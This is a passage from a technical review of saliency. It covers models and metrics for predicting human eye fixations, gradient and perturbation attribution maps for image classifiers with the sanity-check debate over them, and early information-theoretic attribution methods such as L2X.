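They tested MISS on five sets of photographs with gaze recordings, using the version of AUC that takes its unfixated locations from other pictures. AWS is a model from 2012. The centre-weighted version of MISS gives pixels near the middle of the picture more weight in the count.

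| Model | Bruce | Cerf | Judd | ImgSal | PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itti and colleagues | 0.656 | 0.681 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.773 |
| SUN | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.806 | 0.868 | 0.804 |
| AIM | 0.697 | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.854 | 0.803 |
| AWS | 0.717 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.869 | 0.811 |
| MISS, plain | 0.680 | 0.743 | 0.807 | 0.865 | 0.802 |
| MISS, centre-weighted | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.804 |

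Plain MISS scored higher than Itti and colleagues' model on all five collections, but AIM and AWS each beat it on four. (AIM's 0.756 may be a misprint, since Rahman and Bruce mark lower scores in that column as the best.) Searching over window sizes therefore brought no clear gain over AIM's single size. The two versions of MISS share a definition, yet their scores on the Cerf photographs differ by 0.122, more than any two of the other models differ on any collection. Rahman and Bruce also tried many settings and found that shrinking the pictures to a quarter of their size usually gave the best results, so they chose the settings partly by using the gaze data. The scores are therefore poor evidence for one definition over another.

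MISS did well at marking whole objects when Rahman and Bruce combined it with a program that proposes object outlines. On one collection, the centre-weighted version had an F-score of 0.855. The F-score combines missed and wrongly marked pixels into a single number up to 1. The same program with graph-based saliency scored 0.853, so the outlines probably accounted for most of the performance. On another collection, the best combined version reached only 0.535, against 0.612 for a rival method. Marking objects needed all 25 windows, from 3 to 125 pixels across, while predicting fixations needed only some of the smaller ones.

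The definition extends to anything with neighbours in space or time. Rahman and Bruce applied it to a three-dimensional model with 172,974 points by replacing colour with the direction the surface faces at each point. They also linked it to the brain through *divisive normalisation*, in which a neuron's response is divided by the activity of its neighbours. Under certain statistical assumptions, this division amounts to calculating how likely the response is, given the responses around it.

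Their last comparison was with SALICON, a neural network that predicts gaze. They acknowledged that such networks scored considerably better on some standard benchmarks because the networks recognise objects and context. But they also showed pictures in which one item plainly differed from its surroundings. For these pictures, SALICON's map was counterintuitive, while the MISS map picked out the odd item.

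## How well the definitions predict gaze, 2005 to 2026

Tests against recorded eye movements did not settle which definition of saliency was best. In 2008, Gao and colleagues reported a higher AUC for discriminant saliency than for AIM. In 2010, Xu and colleagues reported the opposite order: 0.680 for AIM, 0.668 for SUN, 0.640 for discriminant saliency and 0.615 for the model of Itti and colleagues. The definitions had not changed, so the reversal probably came from differences in the photographs, program settings or scoring.

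### A blob in the middle

People look at the centre of a picture more often than its edges, a tendency called *centre bias*. Photographers also often put their subjects in the middle, so a model that marks the subject and a model that marks the middle will often mark the same area. The psychologist Benjamin Tatler showed that centrally placed subjects don't explain centre bias, as Nuthmann, Einhäuser and Schütz (2017) note in *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*.

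A blurred blob in the middle, the same for every picture, therefore scores well above chance. Some saliency models contain such a blob. In graph-based visual saliency, places in the middle get higher values because they have more neighbours than places at the border.

Whether the blob helps depends on which places the AUC uses for comparison. Suppose viewers of one photograph fixate a lamp in the middle four times as often as an average place, and a lamp near the edge twice as often. In other photographs, they fixate the same middle place four times as often as average and the same edge place half as often. If the comparison places come evenly from the whole picture, the best map ranks places by how often viewers fixate them, so the middle lamp comes first. If they come from fixations in other pictures, the best map divides each lamp's figure by the usual figure for its place. The middle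 lamp then scores 4/4 = 1 and the edge lamp scores 2/0.5 = 4, so the edge lamp comes first.

Researchers also used many other metrics. Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011), in *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection*, counted eight in 25 studies. One was the KL divergence. Itti and Baldi, and also Hou and Zhang, had used a version that compares a map's values at fixated places with its values elsewhere. This version has a serious fault. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* shows that inverting a map, so that its brightest places become its darkest, leaves the score unchanged, because the divergence measures how much the two sets of values differ but not which set is higher. The fault doesn't undermine Itti and Baldi's result, since they also reported that 72% of saccades went to places of above-average surprise.

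### Bits per fixation

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2015), in *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics*, proposed a remedy: turn every model into a probability distribution over the places where a fixation may land, and score the probabilities. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the places of N fixations on an image I. Let p̂(x | I) be the probability that the model gives to place x, and p(x) the baseline probability, which comes from fixations on all the other pictures and so captures centre bias. The *information gain* is

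IG = (1/N) Σ log₂ (p̂(xₖ | I) / p(xₖ))

If a model gives a fixated place eight times the baseline probability, it gains log₂ 8, or 3 bits, there. If it gives the next fixated place a quarter of the baseline probability, it loses 2 bits, so its average over the two fixations is 0.5 bits. A model that only reproduces the baseline, which already favors the center of the image, scores zero.

Information gain can also distinguish between maps that have the same AUC. In the display of 99 vertical bars and one horizontal bar, suppose one model makes the probability of fixating a bar proportional to the bar's self-information, −log₂ p, and another makes it proportional to 1/p. The first model predicts that 82% of fixations will land on the horizontal bar, and the second predicts 50%. The viewer in the earlier example made eight of ten fixations on the horizontal bar. Both models rank the bars identically,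 so both have an AUC of 0.9 for this viewer. Against a baseline of equal probability for every bar, the first model gains 4.59 bits per fixation and the second gains 4.32. The maximum possible gain is 4.60 bits, the KL divergence calculated earlier. This viewer is invented, so these results aren't evidence for either theory, but results from a real experiment could be.

The test of published models did not make that comparison. Most designers had aimed for a good AUC, which depends only on rank, so Kümmerer and his co-authors transformed each map with the rank-preserving curve that best fitted the gaze data, and also fitted a centre bias and an amount of blur. After such fitting, −log₂ p and 1/p would give the same predictions. The results therefore show how well a model ranks the places in a picture, but little about whether its original values are the right size.

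In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) showed that no single map can perform well under all the usual metrics. They instead calculated the best map for each metric from a model's fixation probabilities, which made model rankings consistent across metrics.

### A third of what the picture could explain

A score in bits needs a ceiling, because viewers differ and no model can predict every fixation. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, the 2014 preprint of the work, estimates the ceiling by predicting each viewer's fixations from a blurred map of everyone else's. Wilming and colleagues had found that a model that uses information about an individual viewer's habits can exceed such a ceiling, so the ceiling applies only to predictions about viewers in general.

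The test used 463 photographs. Predicting where a viewer would look from other viewers' fixations set the ceiling, at 2.1 bits per fixation more than a prediction spread evenly over the picture. That is about as much information as always knowing which quarter of the picture the eye would land in. Centre bias alone gave a gain of 0.89 bits, and the best model, a 2014 ensemble of neural networks called eDN, gave 1.29. The model captured 0.40 of the 1.20 bits that remained after centre bias, or 34% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The ceiling is a cautious estimate, and a less cautious one would lower the share to 22%.

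AIM and Boolean Map-based Saliency took second and third place. SUN and two versions of Itti and colleagues' model ranked lower. AIM thus did well against its contemporaries but captured less than a third of the explainable information. Before the researchers added a centre bias and blur, many of the models predicted fixations worse than a centre bias alone did.

On a second set of 200 greyscale pictures, the best model captured only 22% of the possible gain. None of these pictures showed people, and all were random crops of larger ones, which removes the effect of photographers centring their subjects. eDN was missing from this comparison because its code was not yet public.

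A simple rule that ignored the picture did as well as the best saliency model, scoring 1.30 bits. It combined centre bias with people's tendency to look next at somewhere close to their previous fixation. The data showed no sign of the inhibition of return that Koch and Ullman had built into their design. A model that assigns probabilities doesn't need it, because no single place is certain to attract the next fixation.

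### Information as a cause and as a yardstick

Information gain measures how well a model predicts gaze, and it applies equally well to models that are not based on information theory. Under AIM and the other definitions, information is instead a cause of gaze, and people look at a place because it is rare or surprising.

A model's high information gain, measured in bits, is not evidence that people seek information. For example, if a set of photographs is full of faces and viewers look mostly at them, a model that only marks faces will have a high information gain, even though faces are common in these pictures and may carry little self-information.

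AIM's high rank supports the claim that rare places tend to attract gaze, but eDN did better without assuming that rarity matters. AIM did worst on a picture in which viewers looked at text in the lower part, and the pictures on which eDN missed the most explainable information tended to contain faces. People have a particular interest in faces and writing that a measure of rarity doesn't capture.

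### Networks that learned from gaze

There were too few photographs with recorded fixations to train a large neural network from scratch. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) therefore uses features from AlexNet, a network already trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet collection. Only the final step, which combines the features into a map, is trained on gaze data. Deep Gaze I captured 56% of the explainable information, compared with eDN's 34%. *DeepGaze II* (2016), from the same research group, raised the share to 87%.

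The output is a perceptual saliency map rather than an attribution map, because the last step fits it to human fixations.

Such networks soon dominated the public benchmarks. Borji, Tavakoli and Bylinskii (2019) report in *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* that by October 2018 researchers had submitted 85 models to MIT300, which tests predictions against the withheld fixations of 39 viewers on 300 photographs. The top five models on both main metrics were all neural networks, although predictions from other people's fixations still did better. Older models sometimes beat the networks where simple contrast matters, as MISS had with its odd-item pictures. The networks also missed some things that draw people's gaze, such as the object that someone in the picture is looking at.

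Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) report in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* that the best models are close to the ceiling on existing benchmarks. But performance fell by around 40% when they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. Training on a wider variety of datasets did not close the gap, and they trace nearly 60% of it to biases specific to each dataset. A high score on one benchmark therefore partly reflects that benchmark's pictures, viewers and viewing conditions, and doesn't measure the share of human gaze that researchers understand.

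### Contrast, objects and meaning

The success of the DeepGaze models suggests that people look at objects more than at contrast, but it doesn't prove this. A network trained to recognise objects also learns edges and textures, and objects usually have more contrast than their background, so a model that only marks high contrast will still mark many objects.

In an earlier study, Nuthmann and Einhäuser measured several properties of the same scene patches. Edge density, clutter and the number of separate segments each helped to predict whether viewers fixated a patch. Brightness and contrast did not improve the prediction once the other properties were known.

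Kollmorgen, Nortmann and colleagues (2010), in *Influence of Low-Level Stimulus Features, Task Dependent Factors, and Spatial Biases*, separated contrast from meaning more directly. They cut soft-edged patches from photographs of faces and forests and showed a few at a time on a grey background. The 75 viewers had to classify each display, for example by naming one of four facial expressions.

The researchers then measured how much information each patch gave about the answer. With four possible answers, a patch carries no information if viewers divide evenly among them and 2 bits if all viewers agree. This measure also treats information as a cause of gaze, but it depends on the question as well as the picture. The researchers compared it with the patch's brightness and texture contrast, and with a prediction from the patch's position that allowed for centre bias and the usual length of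 eye movements. The table gives the correlation of each measure with how often viewers fixated a patch.

| Task | Contrast | Information about the answer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a face's expression | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Tell whether a face is male or female | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Find signs of people in a forest | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Tell whether a forest scene is open or closed | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

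Contrast was the weakest measure in every task, and its correlation was not statistically significant for expressions or for open and closed scenes. In the search for signs of people, however, contrast predicted fixations about as well as information did. Some of information's apparent effect in that search overlapped with the other measures, and its separate contribution was smaller than contrast's.

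Information about the answer also predicts gaze imperfectly. In one display, a patch showing a smiling mouth carried 1.84 bits and one showing an eye carried 0.40, yet viewers looked at the mouth only slightly more often. People may look at eyes out of habit, whatever the question. All four measures describe isolated patches, so the results may not apply to complete scenes, where viewers can pick out the next target from its surroundings.

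### Gaze and the colours of surfaces

*Directing gaze to maximize surface color information from natural scenes* (Foster, Amano and Nascimento, 2026) measured what people learn from their fixations, considering only the first stage of vision, the three kinds of colour-sensitive cone in the retina. For every fixated point, the study calculated the cones' response to the spectrum of light from the scene, including some noise. The mutual information between the spectra and the responses measures how well the cones can tell the surfaces apart, and each extra bit doubles the number of surfaces they can distinguish.

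Seven people searched 20 outdoor scenes for a small grey sphere. The median information from their fixations was 5.8 bits, enough to distinguish about 57 surfaces. Foster and colleagues drew the same number of fixations from the probabilities predicted by DeepGaze IIE, a later version that combines several pretrained networks, and these gave 6.1 bits. In a second experiment, five people looked freely at seven scenes, and their fixations gave 5.1 bits, compared with 4.7 for the model's. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both experiments, so neither shows whether people's fixations or the model's provide more information.

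Foster and colleagues estimated that the best possible choice of points in the search scenes would give 6.8 to 7.2 bits, so people achieved 81% to 86% of the maximum. They concluded that people direct their gaze to maximise information about surface colour.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Points chosen at random also give a lot of information, and the median advantage of human fixations over random points was only 0.5 bits in the search task and 0.7 bits in free viewing. If random points gave about 5.3 bits in the search scenes, human fixations achieved between a quarter and a third of the possible improvement over random. In up to five of the 20 scenes, human fixations did no better than random points.

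The result for DeepGaze IIE weakens the conclusion further. The model was trained to imitate where people look, not to gather colour information, yet its fixations gathered about as much as people's did. In some scenes its fixations fell in quite different places from theirs, and the difference in location was only weakly related to the difference in information. Many sets of places are evidently about equally informative, so gathering colour information can't explain why people choose one set over another. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't predict where people will look.

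The study still supports the weaker claim that ordinary gaze samples the colours of a scene efficiently. People could do this as a by-product of looking at varied objects. The absolute numbers also depend on the assumed noise in the cones. Raising it from 2% to 5% lowered the figure for the search fixations from 5.8 bits to 3.4.

### What the viewer is trying to do

Most gaze datasets come from viewers with no particular task, and models trained on them do worse when viewers have one. In *Task-dependence in scene perception* (Backhaus, Engbert and colleagues, 2020), 32 students stood in front of a large screen and viewed each photograph for eight seconds while counting the people, counting the animals, guessing the country or guessing the time of day. The table shows how well DeepGaze II and the fixations of other students with the same task predicted each student's fixations, in bits per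 fixation above a prediction that spreads fixations evenly over the image.

| Task | DeepGaze II | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the country | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Guess the time of day | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Count the people | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| Count the animals | −0.10 | 0.75 |

When students counted animals, DeepGaze II predicted their fixations slightly worse than a map that gives every place the same probability. Their gaze was still fairly predictable, since predictions from other students' fixations scored 0.75 bits. DeepGaze II did poorly because it had learned from a different activity. These scores include centre bias, which DeepGaze II adds to its predictions, so they are not comparable with the 87% above.

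Centre bias varied with the task later in viewing. In the first 400 milliseconds, gaze averaged between 5.6 and 5.8 degrees from the centre in all four tasks. After 1.2 seconds, it averaged 9.7 degrees when students guessed the time and 10.9 degrees when they counted animals. Evenly spread gaze would average 12 degrees. A baseline from one task can therefore be wrong for another, and changing the baseline changes every model's information gain.

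According to SUN, a map of self-information alone should predict gaze poorly during a search, because it leaves out the formula's target and location terms. If such a map fails in a search, that doesn't count against the full formula. The students who counted people seem to have used something like the location term. Backhaus and colleagues suggest that they looked at places where people were likely to be, as well as at the people there.

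## Neural networks take over the name, 2010 to 2018

An image classifier always has a task, as the students who counted animals did. It gives a picture a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "horse" or "sports car", and picks the class with the highest score. Around 2010, machine-learning researchers began to ask which parts of an input a particular score depended on, and by 2013 some called the answer a saliency map.

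### The slope of a prediction

Most earlier methods for ranking a classifier's inputs gave one ranking for a whole data set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues explained each prediction separately. Their *explanation vector* is the gradient ∇p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to a class for an input x. The gradient lists the rates at which p changes as each feature increases.

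They tested it on a classifier that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. The classifier's only input was the number of each of 142 molecular fragments in the compound. They trained it on 2,000 compounds and computed explanation vectors for another 4,512. When they ranked the fragments by average gradient, nine of the ten known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. The vectors also captured an exception that a single ranking for all compounds would have missed. Fragments called epoxides make most compounds mutagenic but not steroids, and the gradients for epoxides in steroids were just below zero.

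Baehrens and colleagues also described a weakness that later methods tried to fix. If one class lies between two others along a line, its probability peaks at its centre. The gradient there is zero, even though position along the line alone determines the class.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a deep neural network with 1,000 classes and called the result an image-specific class saliency map. They started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class c and picture I is

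S(I) = wᵀI + b

Each pixel has a weight in w, and the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to any given picture I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A colour picture has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took their absolute values and kept the largest:

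M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

If the derivatives at a pixel are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map's value there is 0.5. The map drops the minus sign, so it doesn't show that more green would lower the score. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives when training a network, produces the whole map in a single backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to find objects, although the network had been trained only on labels such as "horse", not on where the objects were. For each picture, they sampled the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest map values and the background's from the lowest 30%. A standard segmentation program then divided the picture by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected area marked as object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error of 46.4% with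 five guesses allowed per picture. The winning entry, which was trained on boxes, had 29.9%, and their own entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had 50.0%.

This is good evidence that a classifier's gradients tend to be large on the object. It is weaker evidence about what the network relied on, because the colour program filled in whatever the map left out, and a map that correctly shows the network relied on a copyright tag gets no credit when maps are scored on finding horses.

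### What the new definition left out

The 2013 paper cites thirteen works, none of them on human attention, and doesn't explain the word "saliency". The meaning is different here, because the paper's maps don't measure how rare or surprising a pixel is. For a picture with three pixels and the linear score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0x₃, the derivatives are 3, −2 and 0. The map takes their absolute values, so it is 3, 2, 0 for every such picture. If the first two pixels are black and the third is white, the third stands out but gets the lowest value.

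A deep network's saliency map changes from picture to picture because the slope of the score changes. But the calculation never uses the probability of a feature, either within the picture or in past experience. The training pictures affect the weights, so features that are common in them can affect the map indirectly, though the map doesn't separate this influence from others.

Gao and Vasconcelos's discriminant saliency, in its original form for object recognition, is the older definition closest to the gradient, but it is measured in bits. The gradient is measured in score per unit of brightness, and the scale of the score is arbitrary.

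Loog's formula also uses derivatives, but it takes them with respect to position and involves no classifier. A gradient map takes derivatives with respect to pixel value, which measure how fast the classifier's score changes as the pixel at a fixed position gets brighter. For an image of a blank wall, Loog's formula gives zero everywhere, while the three-pixel classifier's gradient map is still 3, 2, 0. Doubling the contrast of a one-dimensional image quadruples Loog's saliency but leaves the linear classifier's map unchanged.

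| | Perceptual saliency map | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour it explains | Human viewers | One particular model |
| What a high value means | The place should attract attention | The output depends strongly on that part of the input |
| Relative to which distribution | Features in the surroundings, in the whole picture or in past experience | None for a gradient; other methods use a baseline picture or a set of altered copies |
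| What would show it wrong | People look elsewhere | Altering the marked parts barely changes the output, or the map stays the same for a different model |

An attribution map can be correct even when the classifier has a large error. Baehrens and colleagues point out that an explanation only has to account for the label the model gave.

### Covering parts of the picture

A *perturbation map* comes from altering the input and observing the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of a picture to find which ones affected the classifier's output. In the usual version, a program slides a grey or black square across the picture and records how far the class score drops at each position. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires running the model many times. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026)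 measured about 11 seconds per picture for this method and 0.03 seconds for a gradient map.

Removing one part of an image at a time can miss parts that provide the same evidence. Suppose a picture contains two horses, and a classifier's score for "horse" is 1 if at least one is visible. Covering either horse leaves the score at 1, so the map is zero on both. The gradient is also zero if the score has levelled off, the problem that Baehrens and colleagues described.

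RISE, a later method, covers random parts of the picture thousands of times and gives each pixel the model's average score on the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. If the picture has two horses, each hidden independently half the time, and the model scores 1 whenever either is visible, horse pixels average 1 and background pixels average 0.75, so the horses stand out. LIME, another method, fits a simple linear model to the scores of such altered copies and uses that linear model's weights as the map.

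Other standard attribution scores work differently:

- Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline picture, often a black one, by the average gradient on the straight path from the baseline to the actual picture.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the picture, each with different random noise.
- SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over every order in which one could add the features.

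If the two horses fade in together from an empty field, and the score rises in proportion until it reaches 1 halfway through, Integrated Gradients gives each horse 0.5. The Shapley value is also 0.5 for each, because the first horse added contributes 1, the second contributes nothing, and each horse comes first in half of the possible orders.

Explanation by leaving things out was linked to information theory well before 2013. Baehrens and colleagues describe a 1992 method by Suermondt for explaining the conclusions of an expert system. It measures the importance of a piece of evidence by the KL divergence between the system's probabilities with and without it. If a system gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 with the evidence and 0.5 without it, the importance is 0.9 × log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Nobody called this saliency, although it resembles Bayesian surprise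 more than a gradient map does.

### The sanity checks

By 2018 there were many attribution methods, and people often chose between them by how convincing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on appearance.

The first test compared a trained network's maps before and after its weights were replaced with random numbers. It replaced them cumulatively from the output layer down to the input, and also one layer at a time. The second test shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network's accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing. If a method gives much the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining what the correctly trained network learned about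 the labels. For example, if a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would explain nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They measured how similar two saliency maps were using rank correlation and two measures of visual structure.

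Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last layer with a spatial layout, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero.

*Guided backpropagation* is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values each time the backward pass goes through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input. Its maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but it failed the randomisation test because they barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, failed as well.

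Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between these maps and the originals stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the values, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. So the maps still marked the bird, but no longer showed which pixels counted for the class and which against it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

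The multiplication by the input explains the outline. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient, and the digit's shape survives even if the gradient is pure noise. For a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel's weight times its difference from the baseline. (The paper prints half that amount, but then the values would not add up to the change in score, as they should.)

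### An edge detector with no model

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without training data or a classifier. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. A viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird can easily mistake the bird's outline for an explanation of the label "bird".

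"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) used a single-layer network to show how a network's structure can make some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Each unit applies the same 3 by 3 filter to a small patch of the image, then a ReLU, and the network's output is the sum of all the units. Nine units cover each pixel, and the gradient there is the sum of the filter weights linking the pixel to the units that are on. In an area of uniform brightness, the nine units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs. The edges therefore appear in the map even when the filter is random.

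A map that doesn't depend on a classifier's weights can't explain the classifier, but this independence is no fault in a model of bottom-up attention. AIM and Loog's formula use only the picture and some choice of features, so their maps can't depend on a classifier's weights. The Harris detector, which Loog and Lauze derived from rarity, itself detects places where brightness changes. Guided backpropagation may well mark places that people look at, but that wouldn't make it an explanation of the network.

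A map that looks like an edge detector's output can still depend on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a perturbation method that can produce such maps, and repeats the first test on 100 ImageNet pictures. After full randomisation, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.28, and the areas they selected hardly overlapped.

### Replies

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly made the first defence, of Integrated Gradients, in *A Note about* (2018), which answered an earlier version of the sanity-check work. Under each map of a handwritten digit they printed the sum of its raw values, which approximates the difference between the network's score for the digit and its score for a black picture. Adebayo and colleagues had rescaled every map to the same range, which removes that information. They replied that the rescaling makes no difference to how people see the maps.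 Both points seem right, but they concern different uses, since someone who reads the numbers can learn more than someone who looks at a heat map.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the model's parameters. It also found that the conclusions about images do not apply directly to text.

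In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld raised the more basic objection that the choice of task confounds the test. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, as a trained network should. In that case, a good method would give the same map for both. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object.

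Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differs from the correct map for an untrained one. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to classify the digit and another the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's map was bright only on the espresso, while an untrained network's was bright on both. Plain gradients did equally well, so the checks gave Yona and Greenfeld no reason to prefer one method to the other.

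Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but the evidence is example maps for a few invented tasks. It doesn't overturn the result on ordinary photographs, where guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for a trained ImageNet classifier as for one with random weights, and so can't be used to find a fault in the classifier. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation has to depend on the model. They object that the test is too weak to choose between the many methods that pass it, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

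The outcome also depends on how one compares the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a small medical-imaging network with a built-in map. The top tenth of patches in the maps from before and after overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity of the two maps was 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. That score looks like a clear failure when taken alone, but smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically. Integrated Gradients changed the most in this test, whereas in 2018 it had seemed to change too little.

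### Faithfulness in current vision models

An attribution map is *faithful* if the parts it marks actually drive the model's output. Passing the sanity checks doesn't guarantee this, because a map can change with the model and still mark the wrong parts. The usual test, called deletion, is to remove patches of the picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls.

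The test has to put something in place of the removed patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four ways of handling them in a classifier for breast MRI scans: blacking them out, whiting them out, filling them with the scan's lowest brightness, or excluding them from the network's calculations. The classifier is a *vision transformer*, which cuts a picture into patches and combines them using learned weights. These weights are called attention but are unrelated to gaze. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

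| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When Poolpol and colleagues replaced patches with black, removing them in random order did about as well as following any map. The black was far outside the range of real scans, which probably lowered the classifier's confidence whichever patches were removed. When they excluded the patches instead, the maps clearly beat the random order. They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the method of removal. Their figures support this better for the gap between the maps and chance than for the order of the best two, whose margins of error overlap in every column. The classifier was also right only 57% of the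 time, on a hard task.

The same caution applies to scores in papers that introduce a new method. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports that its method, BiCAM, beat three others on ImageNet, scoring 0.382 against the runner-up's 0.369. The score is the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. The test replaced removed patches with zeros, and a different filling might change a lead this small.

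Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight image classifiers, from ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, to several kinds of transformer. They ranked the methods on each classifier by how often the map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, then compared the rankings for each pair of classifiers. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. Plain gradients hit the box in 82% of pictures on ResNet-50 but 65% on a standard vision transformer, and a random pixel would hit it in 61%. Grad-CAM hit it in 98% of pictures on ResNet-50 and 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention.

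Scoring maps against a box favors compact ones. On one transformer, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel was inside the box every time, but only 51% of the map's brightness lay within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 18%, and none of the methods scored this way exceeded 60%. These figures measure how well a map matches the object's location, not how faithful it is to the model.

Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness directly by correlating a map's values with the changes in output when they altered small sets of pixels. Every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly in a statistical test. These results may reflect the measure more than the maps. Each alteration affected 224 values in a picture of 50,176 pixels, probably too few to change the output much, and they ran 20 alterations per picture instead of the usual 100. They limit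 their conclusion to these settings.

New methods can still fail older tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, whose maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of the network received random weights. The paper treats this test as one diagnostic among others, citing earlier criticism of tests that randomise from the top layer down. Larger models do not consistently produce maps that locate objects better, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

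*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports tests of whether the maps help real users in practical situations. The maps were enough to reveal biases in simple cases, but they were of little use for understanding a model in complex ones. A copyright tag is presumably a simple case, because anyone who sees that the map is bright there knows that the tag has nothing to do with horses.

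## Information measures return to explain classifiers, 2018 to 2026

A saliency map can reveal that a classifier relies on a copyright tag, but it doesn't show how much of the prediction came from the tag, because gradients and Grad-CAM values have no natural unit. From 2018, several groups of machine-learning researchers measured attribution in bits. They applied mutual information, pointwise mutual information and the KL divergence to the parts of an input and a classifier's output. Vision scientists had already applied these measures to image features and fixations.

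### Choosing the most informative features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, asked which k features of an input give the most information about a model's output. A feature here can be a word in a review or a patch of a picture, and the user chooses k. If X_S stands for the selected features and Y for the model's output, their method, L2X, looks for the selection rule that maximises

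I(X_S; Y)

Like L2X, Gao and Vasconcelos's first version of discriminant saliency looked for features that reveal a class. But L2X picks different features for each input, and its Y is the model's output rather than the true class. A correct selection can therefore include a copyright tag if the model relies on it.

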